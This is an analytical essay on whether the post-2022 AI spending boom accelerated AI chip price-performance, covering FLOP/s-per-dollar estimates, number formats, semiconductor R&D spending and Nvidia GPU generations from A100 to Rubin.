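# Did the AI investment boom after 2022 speed up gains in AI hardware price-performance?

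## What price-performance measures, and how fast it rose before the boom

Price-performance is how much computing speed a given sum of money buys. For the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs), analysts usually divide the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do per second by its price. This ratio has risen by roughly a third a year for most of two decades. That growth and bigger budgets have allowed developers to train ever larger models.

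Spending on AI chips and data centers boomed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware for Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, and that the hardware for xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025, cost $7 billion. Much of this money goes to chip makers, especially Nvidia, and they spend part of their revenue on research, so the boom may have made chips improve faster. Testing this requires knowing how fast price-performance was rising before the boom, and published estimates range from 26% to 51% a year.

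### Counting the operations

An AI model spends most of its computing time multiplying large tables of numbers. To do this, the chip repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Engineers count each of these steps as two floating-point operations and measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. One TFLOPS is a trillion FLOP/s.

Manufacturers quote theoretical peak performance, which assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy on every clock cycle, and real programs fall short of it. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) note that Nvidia even calculates its peaks at the "boost" clock, a speed the chip can hold only for a limited time before it gets too hot. They still use the peaks, as other researchers do, because no benchmark program covers every chip from 2007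 to 2025.

This exaggeration distorts the growth rate only if it changes from chip to chip, and it may be growing. A chip has to fetch its numbers from memory, and in the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues the ratio of 16-bit arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth (the rate at which data reach the chip) rose by 32.5% a year. More and more programs are therefore likely to leave the arithmetic units idle while data arrive. Memory bandwidth per dollar rose by only 7.8% a year. According to Pilz and colleagues, Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the raw computing power of its H100 but runs trained models about as well on some workloads, because its memory is fast.

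A chip's speed also depends on how many bits it uses to store each number, which can be 32 (FP32), 16 (FP16), 8 (FP8) or 4 (FP4). Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise, much as "$15 billion" is less precise than a sum down to the cent, but it also requires less memory and smaller circuits. On the specialized parts of an AI chip, speed usually doubles each time the number of bits halves. AI developers have found ways to work with less precise numbers. According to Pilz and colleagues, training relied mainly on 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade, and has begun to move to 8.

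Manufacturers of some chips claim a further doubling of performance for "sparse" data, in which at least two of every four neighboring values are zero. Much data does not fit this pattern, so careful comparisons use the figure without the doubling, called dense performance. Dense FP16 performance is the most useful measure for comparing generations because nearly every AI chip of the last decade supports it.

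Nvidia's B300, the fastest chip in its 2025 range, shows how much these choices matter. It peaks at 2,250 TFLOPS at dense FP16, 4,500 at sparse FP16 or dense FP8, and 14,000 at dense FP4. The price is the same in every case, so the chip's performance per dollar varies by a factor of six depending on which figure is used.

That is harmless as long as the comparison uses the same line for every chip. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, compares different lines. In the version Nvidia presented in 2024, AI computing power per chip rose a thousandfold in eight years, or by 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues trace this to a comparison of 19 TFLOPS at FP16 in 2016 with 20,000 at sparse FP4 in 2024. Sparsity and the two halvings of number width, from 16 bits to 4, together account for a factor of eight. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold, or some 84% a year.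 Widths cannot keep halving, as the same researchers note, so the gain from narrower numbers is a poor guide to the future.

A measure that corrects for width came from an unexpected quarter. The US Commerce Department, which needed a single number for its controls on chip exports to China, settled on Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = peak dense operations per second (in trillions) × bits per number

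Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as wide doesn't raise a chip's TPP. The B300 scores 36,000 at both FP16 (2,250 × 16) and FP8 (4,500 × 8). It scores 56,000 at FP4 because Nvidia made FP4 about 3.1 times as fast as FP8, rather than the usual 2. The export rules use the highest score, which gives the B300 3.54 times the TPP of the H200, an earlier Nvidia chip with no FP4 support. At dense FP16, the ratio is about 2.3. TPP therefore removes most of the distortion from narrower formats, but some remains in the newest chips.

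### A gain that came once

Nvidia's chips had no dedicated circuits for 16-bit floating-point (FP16) arithmetic until the Pascal generation added them in 2016. In 2017 the Volta generation added tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers at once, while the older units handled numbers singly. The first version took two four-by-four blocks and performed 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the two changes together raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold.

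Nvidia can keep enlarging its tensor cores, as it has done, but introducing them was a one-time event. A long-run trend that includes it therefore overstates the industry's normal rate of improvement. A tenfold gain spread evenly over the eighteen years from 2007 to 2025 is worth nearly 14% a year. By this rough estimate, and assuming tensor cores did not affect prices, a measured trend of 41% a year would have been about 24% without them. The true correction may be larger, because a jump in the middle of a series raises the slope of a fitted line more than the same gain spread evenly would.

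### The price underneath

Chip prices are often harder to find than speeds, which are listed on data sheets. Nvidia gives no official retail price for most of its top data-center chips, and large customers negotiate in private. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore consider a "release price" partly theoretical, and they found one for only 68 of their 102 chips. Discounts can be very large. Pilz and colleagues cite a trade-press account implying that Oak Ridge National Laboratory bought the GPUs for its Summit supercomputer at close to half price.

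Researchers also disagree about which hardware the price should cover. It can cover the chip alone. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so its figure includes a share of the server's other processors and wiring. Pilz and colleagues price entire supercomputers, including the network.

All of these are purchase prices. A rental price is what a cloud company charges for an hour's use of its chip, and it has to cover electricity, cooling, the building and the company's profit as well as the hardware. It can also rise in a shortage, long after the chip's design is final. Operations per rental dollar measure what computing costs a user today. Operations per purchase dollar come closer to measuring what the technology delivers, although the purchase price still includes the chip maker's profit margin. Our World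 in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a widely available series, uses only purchase prices and measures speed at FP32.

Adjusting for inflation makes progress look faster because it raises old prices. With inflation at 2.5% a year, an annual gain of 40.8% before adjustment becomes about 44% in constant dollars. In a year of 8% inflation, a chip whose price stays the same gains 8% in inflation-adjusted price-performance even if the chip itself hasn't improved. The choice of price index therefore matters too. Our World in Data converts prices to 2024 dollars, while Epoch AI and Pilz and colleagues use a producer price index for the data-processing and hosting industry. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave prices unadjusted and let readers apply their own index.

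### Three estimates of the earlier rate

Only one of the main studies, by Epoch AI in 2022, stops before the boom. It merged two older collections of GPU data and removed duplicates and chips from before 2006. That left 470 models that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021, many of them consumer graphics cards. The study fitted a straight line to the logarithm of FLOP/s per dollar, with speed measured at FP32, and found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years.

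Price-performance doubled every 2.95 years for 57 leading chips, those with the best ratio in any given month, and every 2.07 years for 26 chips that researchers had used for machine learning. (A doubling time of D years means growth by a factor of 2^(1/D) a year, so 2.46 years is 33% a year.) Epoch AI distrusted the machine-learning figure, though it looks the most relevant here. Laboratories grew richer over the period and moved from middling chips to the best ones, which would raise the measured rate even if the available hardware had improved no faster. The sample is also small, and the difference from the rate for all GPUs was not statistically significant.

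Earlier estimates varied more widely. Epoch AI lists a 2018 estimate that price-performance doubled every 1.5 years and a 2019 estimate that it doubled every 4.4 years, both for GPUs at FP32. The 2019 work also found a doubling time of 1.8 years for a fused form of FP16, but from only nine data points.

Del Sozzo and colleagues at the MIT FutureTech research group instead studied only Nvidia's data-center GPUs, from 2007 to 2025, reasoning that most AI developers use them. FP16 performance per dollar rose 40.8% a year, and FP32 performance per dollar rose 31.3%. Raw FP16 speed rose much faster, by 62.3% a year, but release prices also rose by 14.8% a year. Performance per dollar improved two to three percentage points more slowly for the best chip of each year than for the whole range, because prices rose fastest for the top chips.

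In the supercomputer study, Pilz and colleagues divided speed by hardware cost for installed systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating, between January 2019 and March 2025. At 16 bits, this ratio grew by a factor of 1.36 a year, about as fast as performance per watt, which grew by a factor of 1.34. When they used each system's best speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits, the ratio grew by a factor of 1.51 a year.

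Where an owner had published no cost, the study estimated one by multiplying the latest known chip price by the number of chips, then by 1.64 for the rest of the server, 1.23 for the network and 0.85 for a bulk discount. It estimates that the result is within a factor of three of the true cost in nine cases out of ten. If a multiplier is wrong by the same proportion every year, it shifts all the estimates equally without affecting the growth rate. But the growth rate could be wrong if the true ratios changed over time. For instance, if discounts shrank once chips became scarce, the study overstates progress in its later years.

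The table puts the results on one scale. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for Epoch AI and 90% intervals for Pilz and colleagues.

| Study | Hardware | Format | Yearly gain in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | 33% (29–36%) |
| Epoch AI | 57 top GPUs, same years | FP32 | 26% (22–31%) |
| Epoch AI | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | FP32 | 40% (25–57%) |
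| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | Dense FP16 | 40.8% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same chips | FP32 | 31.3% |
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–March 2025 | 16-bit | 36% (29–42%) |
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI supercomputers, same years | Best of 32, 16 and 8 bits | 51% (43–60%) |

### Why they differ

Much of the spread comes from number format. At FP32, the broad sample and the Nvidia sample nearly agree, at 33% and 31%, even though one of them includes many gaming cards. The 41% for FP16 reflects both the arrival of tensor cores and a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, because chips from before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits and Del Sozzo and colleagues used those chips' FP32 speeds in the FP16 series. Tensor cores affect Epoch AI's main series much less, because Nvidia's did not speed up 32-bit work until 2020, a year before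 the data end.

The gap between 36% and 51% in the supercomputer study has a similar explanation. Compounded over just over six years, it comes to a factor of about 1.9, close to the doubling a chip gains by going from 16 bits to 8. Pilz and colleagues treat the higher figure with caution because some early machines that could calculate in 8 bits probably never trained a model that way.

Estimates also depend on which chips are included, and researchers disagree about that choice. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman 2024) gives Epoch AI's later estimate. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare that 30% with their own 41% for FP16. They object that Epoch AI gave too much weight to chips that few people use and analyzed tensor cores separately from ordinary arithmetic units, although both take up space on the same piece of silicon. Both objections seem fair if the aim is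 to describe what AI developers could buy. But pooling the two kinds of unit includes the one-time jump of 2017 in the trend, which is a drawback when comparing the years before and after 2022. Inflation can account for only a few points of the spread, and it doesn't help explain this gap, because the 41% is in nominal dollars and would be higher in constant ones.

Neither of the two later studies isolates the period before the boom. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit a single constant rate through 2025, which would average out any acceleration at the end. More than a third of the period that Pilz and colleagues cover falls after ChatGPT's release, but the overlap with the boom is mainly in the prices buyers paid and hardly in the chip designs. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, made up over 90% of the installed performance in their data between 2019 and 2021. The A100, from 2020, was the most common chip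 by 2023, and the H100, which went on sale in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, made up more than half of the total by July 2024.

Epoch AI (2026) reports that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Whether this is an acceleration depends on the baseline, since 49% is well above 33% but slightly below 51%. The 49% figure is based on TPP, which discounts narrower formats, so the 36% for 16-bit supercomputers is a fairer comparison, though still an imperfect one.

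### A faster rate, and what caused it

Evidence that settles whether the rate of improvement rose may do little to show whether extra research raised it, and vice versa.

The growth rate is hard to measure over a short period because chips improve in steps. If a company launches a new chip every two years, each with 1.8 times the performance per dollar of its predecessor, the long-run growth rate is 34% a year. A three-year window will include either one launch or two, so measured growth will be either 22% or 48% a year, even though the long-run rate hasn't changed. Most data sets cover only about three years of the boom. A convincing case for acceleration would have to use the same kind of chip, format, price and inflation index before and after 2022, and find a difference larger than the timing of launches could produce.

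Even a real acceleration could have causes other than research. A company can cut its profit margin or devote more of the chip's area to a narrow number format. It can also release a design that its engineers finished before the boom began. The H100's design, for example, cannot have benefited from money that arrived after its launch. Conversely, a seller that raises its margin during a shortage can hide real technical progress, so a flat trend in price-performance would not prove that the added research achieved nothing. Any causal claim also requires an estimate of how much research grew, because revenue and spending on factories can multiply while the number of engineers working on new chips grows far less.

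## How much research and capital spending rose

Nvidia's revenue has grown much faster than its research spending or research staff. Nvidia (2023) reported sales of $27.0 billion for fiscal 2023, which ended in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. By fiscal 2026, annual sales had reached $215.9 billion, eight times as much. Over the same three years, the company's research spending grew by a factor of 2.5, from about $7.3 billion to $18.5 billion, and its research staff grew by a factor of 1.6, from 19,532 people to about 31,000.

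The dollar figures for fiscal 2026 come from the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* section of Nvidia's annual report. The starting figure for research spending is calculated from a ratio in TrendForce's *Moore Threads, MetaX Reportedly Top NVIDIA in R&D Ratios*. Based on company filings, that article puts research spending at 27.2% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2023 and 8.6% in fiscal 2026.

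In the *Business* chapter of its annual report, Nvidia reports spending $76.7 billion on research since its founding in 1993. It spent more than half of that, $40.1 billion, in the last three fiscal years. Its research spending is also rising faster. Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research in the quarter to April 2026, 58% more than a year earlier, while revenue grew 85%. Chips take years to design, so much of this money was spent too late to affect products on sale before 2026.

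### The industry and its largest companies

The main figures for research spending across the whole chip industry come from the McClean Report, an annual survey formerly published by the market research firm IC Insights and now by TechInsights. It covers companies that make their own chips, companies that only design them, and foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. IC Insights' *Americas' Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2022) puts their research spending at $80.5 billion in 2021. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reports that TechInsights' figure for 2023 is $98.8 billion.

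The figure for 2024 is less certain. TechSpot reports a TechInsights estimate that the 20 largest companies spent nearly $99 billion on research, 17% more than the year before. Particle.news' *Samsung's 71% R&D Surge Reshapes Chip Spending Rankings* puts this at about 96% of the industry's research spending, which implies a total near $103 billion. That total is approximate because Particle.news aggregates other outlets' stories.

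Company figures for 2025 come mostly from CEO Score, a Korean firm that tracks corporate data. Seo Young-wook of the news agency Newspim and SBS Star's *Samsung Electronics invests 90 trillion won in facilities and R&D last year* give its results in won. CEO Score's figure for Nvidia implies an exchange rate of about 1,424 won to the dollar. At that rate, its figures for Intel and AMD agree with the $13.8 billion and $8 billion that TrendForce reports, so the table uses it for the rest. Capital spending is CEO Score's total for research and facilities minus research.

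All amounts are in billions of dollars, and dashes mark missing figures.

| | Revenue 2024 | Revenue 2025 | Research 2021 | Research 2023 | Research 2024 | Research 2025 | Capital spending 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 656 | 793 | 80.5 | 98.8 | about 103 | – | – |
| Nvidia | 130.5 | 215.9 | 7.3 (2022) | 8.7 | 12.9 | 18.5 | 6.1 |
| AMD | 24.1 | 32.5 | – | – | 6.5 | 8.1 | – |
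| Broadcom | 27.8 | 34.3 | – | – | – | 10.9 | – |
| Intel | 49.8 | 47.9 | 15.2 | 16.0 | 16.6 | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| Samsung, chips only | 65.7 | 72.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 | – | – |
| Samsung, whole company | – | – | – | – | 24.1 | 26.5 | 36.6 |
| TSMC | – | – | 4.5 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 40.8 |
| SK Hynix | 44.2 | 60.6 | – | – | – | 4.5 | 20.1 |

Each Nvidia fiscal year is listed under the calendar year that covers most of it, and the company's 2023 figure comes from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. AMD's 2024 research figure comes from PC Gamer's *Intel spent so much cash on research and development last year*. The other companies' revenues are the research firm Gartner's estimates of their chip sales, reported in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor revenue grew 21% in 2025*. Gartner's estimates exclude TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most advanced AI chips, because its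 revenue is a cost to the companies that sell the finished chips.

Estimates of Nvidia's chip revenue depend heavily on definitions. Nvidia's own total includes servers and networking equipment, while Gartner puts the company's 2025 revenue from chips alone at about $126 billion. In early 2025, Gartner (2025) estimated 2024 chip revenue at $46 billion for Nvidia and $626 billion for the industry. It has since raised those estimates to $77 billion and $656 billion, so the Nvidia revision accounts for the whole increase in the industry's total.

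Research spending across the chip industry kept up with revenue in the first years of the boom. IC Insights put research at 13.1% of sales in 2021, and its figures imply sales of about $614 billion that year. Sales then slumped, and research rose to 17.7% of sales in 2023. In 2024, sales were roughly 7% higher than in 2021 and research spending was about 28% higher, although these comparisons combine data from different research firms. The boom's revenue went mostly to a few companies, while the makers of chips for phones, cars and personal computers recovered slowly.

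Revenue grew faster than research spending in 2025. Industry sales rose 21%, while Nvidia, Intel, AMD and TSMC together increased their research spending by about 14%, from $42.3 billion to $48.3 billion. Intel's cuts held down the total, and the other three companies' combined spending rose 34%.

### Against the forecast from before the boom

Chip companies would have spent more on research after 2022 even if ChatGPT had never appeared. IC Insights' *Industry R&D Spending To Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021*, published in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, gives some idea of how much more. It put research spending at $71.4 billion in 2021 and predicted $80.5 billion for 2022, followed by growth of 5.5% a year to $108.6 billion in 2026.

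These numbers are inconsistent. Growth of 5.5% a year from $80.5 billion would give just under $100 billion in 2026, and reaching $108.6 billion would take 7.8% a year. The first two totals seem to be labeled one year late. The same release lists Intel's 2021 research spending as $15.2 billion, about 19% of the industry's, which implies an industry total of $80 billion. Two months later, IC Insights reported $80.5 billion for 2021. Growth of 9% in 2022 and 5.5% a year afterwards would bring that to $108.7 billion in 2026, almost exactly the published figure.

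The correction makes the boom's effect look smaller. Actual spending in 2024 was $103 billion, 10% above the $93.5 billion expected from interpolating between the totals as printed and about 5% above the $97.7 billion expected on the corrected path. In 2023, actual spending was $98.8 billion, about 7% above the $92.6 billion expected on the corrected path.

An excess this small may partly reflect changes in how spending is counted. The McClean Report's 2021 edition put research spending in 2020 at $68.4 billion, according to Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record*. The next edition's figures imply about $71 billion for that year, 4% more. The recent figures are also hard to reconcile. If the top 20 companies spent 17% more in 2024 than in 2023, they spent about $84 billion in 2023. If that was 96% of the industry's spending, the total was $88 billion, which is below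 the forecast. The evidence therefore suggests an excess that is probably under 10% and may be zero.

Nvidia alone could account for most of the roughly $5 billion that the industry spent on research above the forecast. If Nvidia's research spending had grown from 2022 at the industry's forecast rate of 5.5% a year, it would have reached about $8.2 billion in 2024. Nvidia spent $12.9 billion, or $4.7 billion more. Compared with growth in line with the forecast since 2021, Samsung spent $1.6 billion more on chip research in 2024, TSMC spent $0.9 billion more on research, and Intel spent $1.9 billion less. The boom seems to have shifted research toward AI chips more than it increased total research spending.

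Some of the growth also began before the boom. The industry's research spending grew by 4.7% a year from 2011 to 2021 and by about 8.5% a year from 2021 to 2024, but IC Insights had already reported a rise of 13% for 2021 and expected 9% for 2022. TSMC's research spending grew 26% in 2020 and 20% in 2021, but only 8.8% in 2024, during the boom. CEO Score's figure implies a rise of about 24% in 2025, so the boom may have raised TSMC's research spending about two years after it raised Nvidia's sales.

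### From dollars to research effort

A dollar of research spending buys less research when researchers cost more. Economists therefore divide spending by researchers' wages to estimate how much effective work it pays for, which they call research input. At Nvidia, spending per research employee rose 59%, from about $376,000 in fiscal 2023 to $597,000 in fiscal 2026. Research headcount also rose 59%, according to Nvidia and its latest annual report. In proportional terms, hiring and higher spending per person contributed equally to the growth in Nvidia's research spending.

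Pay is one reason for the higher cost. According to Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*, pay, share awards and new hiring were already pushing up operating expenses in fiscal 2024. In fiscal 2026, research and development compensation rose 29% from both hiring and raises.

Nvidia pays its employees partly in shares, and it forecast that this stock compensation would make up about $1.9 billion of its $7.7 billion in operating expenses for the quarter to April 2026. Companies generally record a share award as an expense at its value on the day they grant it, although the employee receives the shares later. According to edgar.tools' *Stock-Based Compensation* (2026), the shares that Nvidia's employees received were worth $8.2 billion on the day of receipt in fiscal 2024 and $22.2 billion in fiscal 2026. The fiscal 2026 figure is more than Nvidia's whole research budget, although it covers all employees.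 Much of this value comes from the rise in Nvidia's share price after the grant and never appears as research spending. But it affects what a rival must offer to hire an Nvidia engineer, so it may raise the cost of chip research across the industry.

Nvidia's spending on computing and infrastructure for research grew 79% in fiscal 2026, even faster than pay. Some of this spending supports chip design, because engineers simulate a chip at length before they have it made. But more than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software, and the company has been releasing its own AI models, such as Nemotron and Cosmos, more often. Training those models uses a lot of computing and does little to make the next chip cheaper to produce. Headcount alone can understate the growth in research effort, because higher pay may attract better engineers. A reasonable range for growth in Nvidia's research as a whole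 is 1.6 to 2.5 times, though the lower end looks safer for chip research alone.

No comparable headcount exists for the industry, but if researchers' pay rose 4% a year from 2021 to 2024, a 28% rise in spending would amount to only about 14% more research. The comparison with the forecast is even more sensitive to pay. If pay grew two percentage points a year faster than forecasters expected from 2022 to 2024, that alone would account for about four of the five points by which spending exceeded the forecast.

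Much of the total also has little to do with AI chips. Intel was the industry's largest research spender through 2024. TechSpot reports that Intel spent much of the money on a new manufacturing process called 18A, and Gartner says its AI accelerators have had limited success. Including Intel in the trend therefore makes the AI boom's research spending look larger before 2025, when the struggling company was trying to catch up, and smaller from 2025 on, when it made cuts.

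Samsung's chip research is harder to isolate because the company also makes phones, televisions and appliances. The Korea Times (2025) reports that the whole company spent a record 35 trillion won, or about $24 billion, on research in 2024. TechInsights attributes only $9.5 billion to chips. CEO Score's figure of 37.7 trillion won for 2025, which puts Samsung ahead of Nvidia, also covers the whole company, so it is a poor measure of chip research. Samsung's chip research spending rose 71% in 2024, but from a low point, and was up 46% from 2021.

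Broadcom, which helps Google and others design custom AI chips, spent $10.9 billion on research in 2025. That figure also overstates its chip research because it includes software. The spending was 17.2% of Broadcom's revenue, according to Edaily, which implies total revenue of about $63 billion. About $34 billion of that came from chips, and much of the rest came from software.

The industry totals are also too low because they omit some research. IC Insights and TechInsights both exclude universities, government laboratories, and makers of production equipment, including the Dutch company ASML, which builds the machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. The totals probably also miss most of the research at Google and Amazon, which design AI chips for their own data centers but are not chip suppliers in the usual sense. If these companies expanded their work on AI hardware faster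 than the chip industry did, relevant research grew more than the totals show.

### Where the capital went

Companies that own chip factories spend much more on capital than on research. TSMC's capital spending in 2025 was about $41 billion, five times its research spending. SK Hynix, the leading supplier of fast memory for AI chips, spent more than four times as much on facilities as on research. Nvidia, which has no chip factories, spent three times as much on research as on capital equipment. Much of the money customers pay for AI chips therefore goes toward making more of them, but part of TSMC's capital spending also paid for the machinery that newer manufacturing processes need.

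Samsung's spending clearly responded to AI demand only in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Its combined investment in research and facilities, across all its businesses, rose from 72.2 trillion won in 2021 to 88.9 trillion in 2023, when the memory market was in a slump and the company's operating profit fell by 85%. It then barely rose, to 89.9 trillion won in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung tops global chipmakers with nearly $59.2 bil. in investment* (2026). Bloomberg's *Samsung to Invest Record $73 Billion in AI Chip Comeback Bid* (2026) reports that Samsung plans to spend more than 110 trillion won on chip capacity and research, up 22%, and that TSMC has a capital budget of roughly $50 billion.

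### Subsidies in the same years

Governments began to subsidize chip making just before the boom, for reasons that had little to do with chatbots. The United States passed its CHIPS Act in August 2022, after pandemic chip shortages and amid worry about dependence on Taiwan. That October, South Korea's parliament was considering larger tax credits for its chip companies, as Kim Pyeonghwa of Asia Economy reported. ChatGPT came out the following month. A simple comparison of spending before and after 2022 therefore combines the effects of the boom and the subsidies.

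Most of the American money is for factories. Of the act's $52.7 billion, $39 billion subsidizes production and $11 billion supports research, according to The Korea Herald (2024). Even if the government spent all the research money in five years, that would be $2.2 billion a year, about 2% of what chip companies spent on research in 2024. Some of it goes to laboratories and cooperatives outside the McClean Report's totals. Subsidies therefore explain little of the rise in research spending, but they could explain much more of the rise in capital spending.

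The Korea Herald also reports a projection that the industry would invest about $2.3 trillion from 2024 to 2032, compared with $720 billion in the decade before the act, with 28% of the new investment in the United States. Even on the extreme assumption that none of the American share would have happened without subsidies, the remainder would average about $184 billion a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. But this is only a projection, and other countries offer subsidies too, so it doesn't establish how much of the rise AI demand caused.

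TrendForce reports that 238 listed Chinese semiconductor companies spent a record 107 billion yuan (about $16 billion) on research in 2025, as the government pushed for self-sufficiency. TechInsights attributed only about 2% of the industry's 2023 research spending, or roughly $2 billion, to Chinese companies. Two years of growth cannot plausibly explain the gap. The larger figure includes companies that make production equipment or package finished chips, which TechInsights excludes. Much of this work aims to reproduce technology that Chinese companies can no longer buy freely abroad, and it is unlikely to have made Nvidia's or Google's chips cheaper.

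Nvidia's research spending is the easiest part of the increase to attribute to the boom, because it grew with the company's AI sales and Nvidia builds no chip factories for governments to subsidize. At Samsung and Intel, the national programs and the companies' efforts to catch up with TSMC could explain the increase at least as well as the boom does.

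## Nvidia's data-center GPUs, from the A100 to Rubin

Rubin, Nvidia's flagship GPU of late 2026, can do 112 times as many operations per second as the A100, its flagship of 2020, when each chip uses its fastest floating-point format. When both use 16-bit numbers (FP16), the ratio is 13. Prices rose too, so performance per dollar rose much less. Dense FP16 performance per dollar grew by about 23% a year after inflation from the A100 to the B300 of 2025, the latest chip with a usable price estimate.

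### Five chips and their prices

Nvidia lists speeds for the H100, B200 and B300 per eight-GPU board, and most of the figures are doubled for sparse data. The H100 board's listed 16,000 TFLOPS at FP16 is therefore 1,000 per GPU for dense data. The B200 and B300, from the Blackwell generation, come in two versions. Each GPU reaches 2,250 TFLOPS at dense FP16 on the eight-GPU boards and 2,500 in the GB200 and GB300 modules, which combine two GPUs with an Nvidia CPU. The table uses the module versions because Epoch AI estimated prices for those.

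Most of the silicon areas, transistor counts and manufacturing processes come from *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, a talk by two Nvidia engineers (Tirumala and Wong, 2024). For Rubin, the transistor count comes from Nvidia and the process from Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. The A100's 312 TFLOPS gives it a TPP of 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold in the export rules that stopped its sale to China in 2022.

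All the prices are estimates. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. For the other chips, it gives performance per dollar relative to an H100 at the 2025 price, which implies a price for each chip. The GB300 has 3.75 times the H100's TPP and 2.33 times its performance per dollar, so its implied price is about 1.6 times the H100's, or $42,000. The same method gives about $37,000 for the GB200 and $12,000 for the A100.

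| | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First volume shipments | mid-2020 | late 2022 | late 2024 | mid-2025 | August–October 2026 |
| Dense FP16, TFLOPS | 312 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Fastest dense floating-point speed, TFLOPS | 312 (FP16) | 2,000 (FP8) | 10,000 (FP4) | 15,000 (FP4) | 35,000 (FP4) |
| TPP | 4,992 | 16,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 140,000 |
| Silicon area, mm² | 826 | 814 | over 1,600 | over 1,600 | two dies, area unpublished |
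| Transistors, billions | 54 | 80 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
| TSMC process | N7 | 4N | 4NP | 4NP | N3P |
| Estimated price at launch | $12,000 | $30,000 | $37,000 | $42,000 | unknown |
| Same price in late-2025 dollars | $15,200 | $32,500 | $38,000 | $42,500 | unknown |

A second estimate supports the ratio between Hopper and Blackwell prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 offers 2.57 times the TPP per dollar of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Since the B300 has 3.54 times the TPP, its price must be about 1.4 times the H200's. Epoch AI's figures give the same ratio between the GB300's price and the H100's price in 2023. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Del Sozzo and colleagues took some prices from Epoch AI's data.

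### The gain at each step

Dividing speed by price in constant dollars gives the gain for each generation.

| Step | Time between launches | Dense FP16 per dollar | Fastest format per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 2.5 years | 1.5 times (18% a year) | 3.0 times (55% a year) |
| H100 to B200 | 2 years | 2.1 times (46% a year) | 4.3 times (107% a year) |
| B200 to B300 | half a year | 0.9 times | 1.3 times |
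| A100 to B300 | 5 years | 2.9 times (23% a year) | 17 times (77% a year) |

The B300 is worse value than the B200 for 16-bit arithmetic, because it costs more and is no faster, but it is better value at FP4. A yearly rate of change would mean little here, since the two launches were only about six months apart.

Growth in the last column comes partly from comparing 16-bit work with 4-bit work. TPP corrects for the number of bits, and TPP per dollar grew by about 34% a year between the A100 and the B300, close to the 33% that Epoch AI measured at FP32 for all GPUs from 2006 to 2021. At dense FP16, growth from the A100 to the B300 was 23% a year, or 18% before adjusting for inflation. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a long-run trend of 41% a year for Nvidia's chips, also before adjusting for inflation, but it would be about 24% without the one-time jump from the arrival of tensor cores.

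Rubin has no row because it does not yet have a reliable price. Its dense FP16 speed is 1.6 times the B300's, and its TPP is 2.3 times as high. Rubin would have to cost less than about $69,000 in 2025 dollars to beat the five-year trend in TPP per dollar, and less than about $52,000 to beat the trend at dense FP16.

### Where the speed came from

The increase in a chip's top speed is the product of four factors: the growth in silicon area, in transistors per unit of area, in FP16 speed per transistor, and in the extra speed from formats narrower than 16 bits. Transistors per unit of area roughly measures better manufacturing, and FP16 speed per transistor roughly measures better design. But a better manufacturing process can also raise the clock speed, which would count as design here. And because memory cells pack more tightly than logic circuits, a change in a chip's layout can look like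 better manufacturing.

| Step | Area | Transistors per area | FP16 speed per transistor | Narrower formats | Fastest speed | Price, constant dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | ×1.0 | ×1.5 | ×2.2 | ×2.0 | ×6.4 | ×2.1 |
| H100 to B200 | ×2.0 | ×1.3 | ×1.0 | ×2.0 | ×5.0 | ×1.2 |
| B200 to B300 | ×1.0 | ×1.0 | ×1.0 | ×1.5 | ×1.5 | ×1.1 |
| B300 to Rubin | ×1.0 (assumed) | ×1.6 | ×1.0 | ×1.5 | ×2.3 | unknown |

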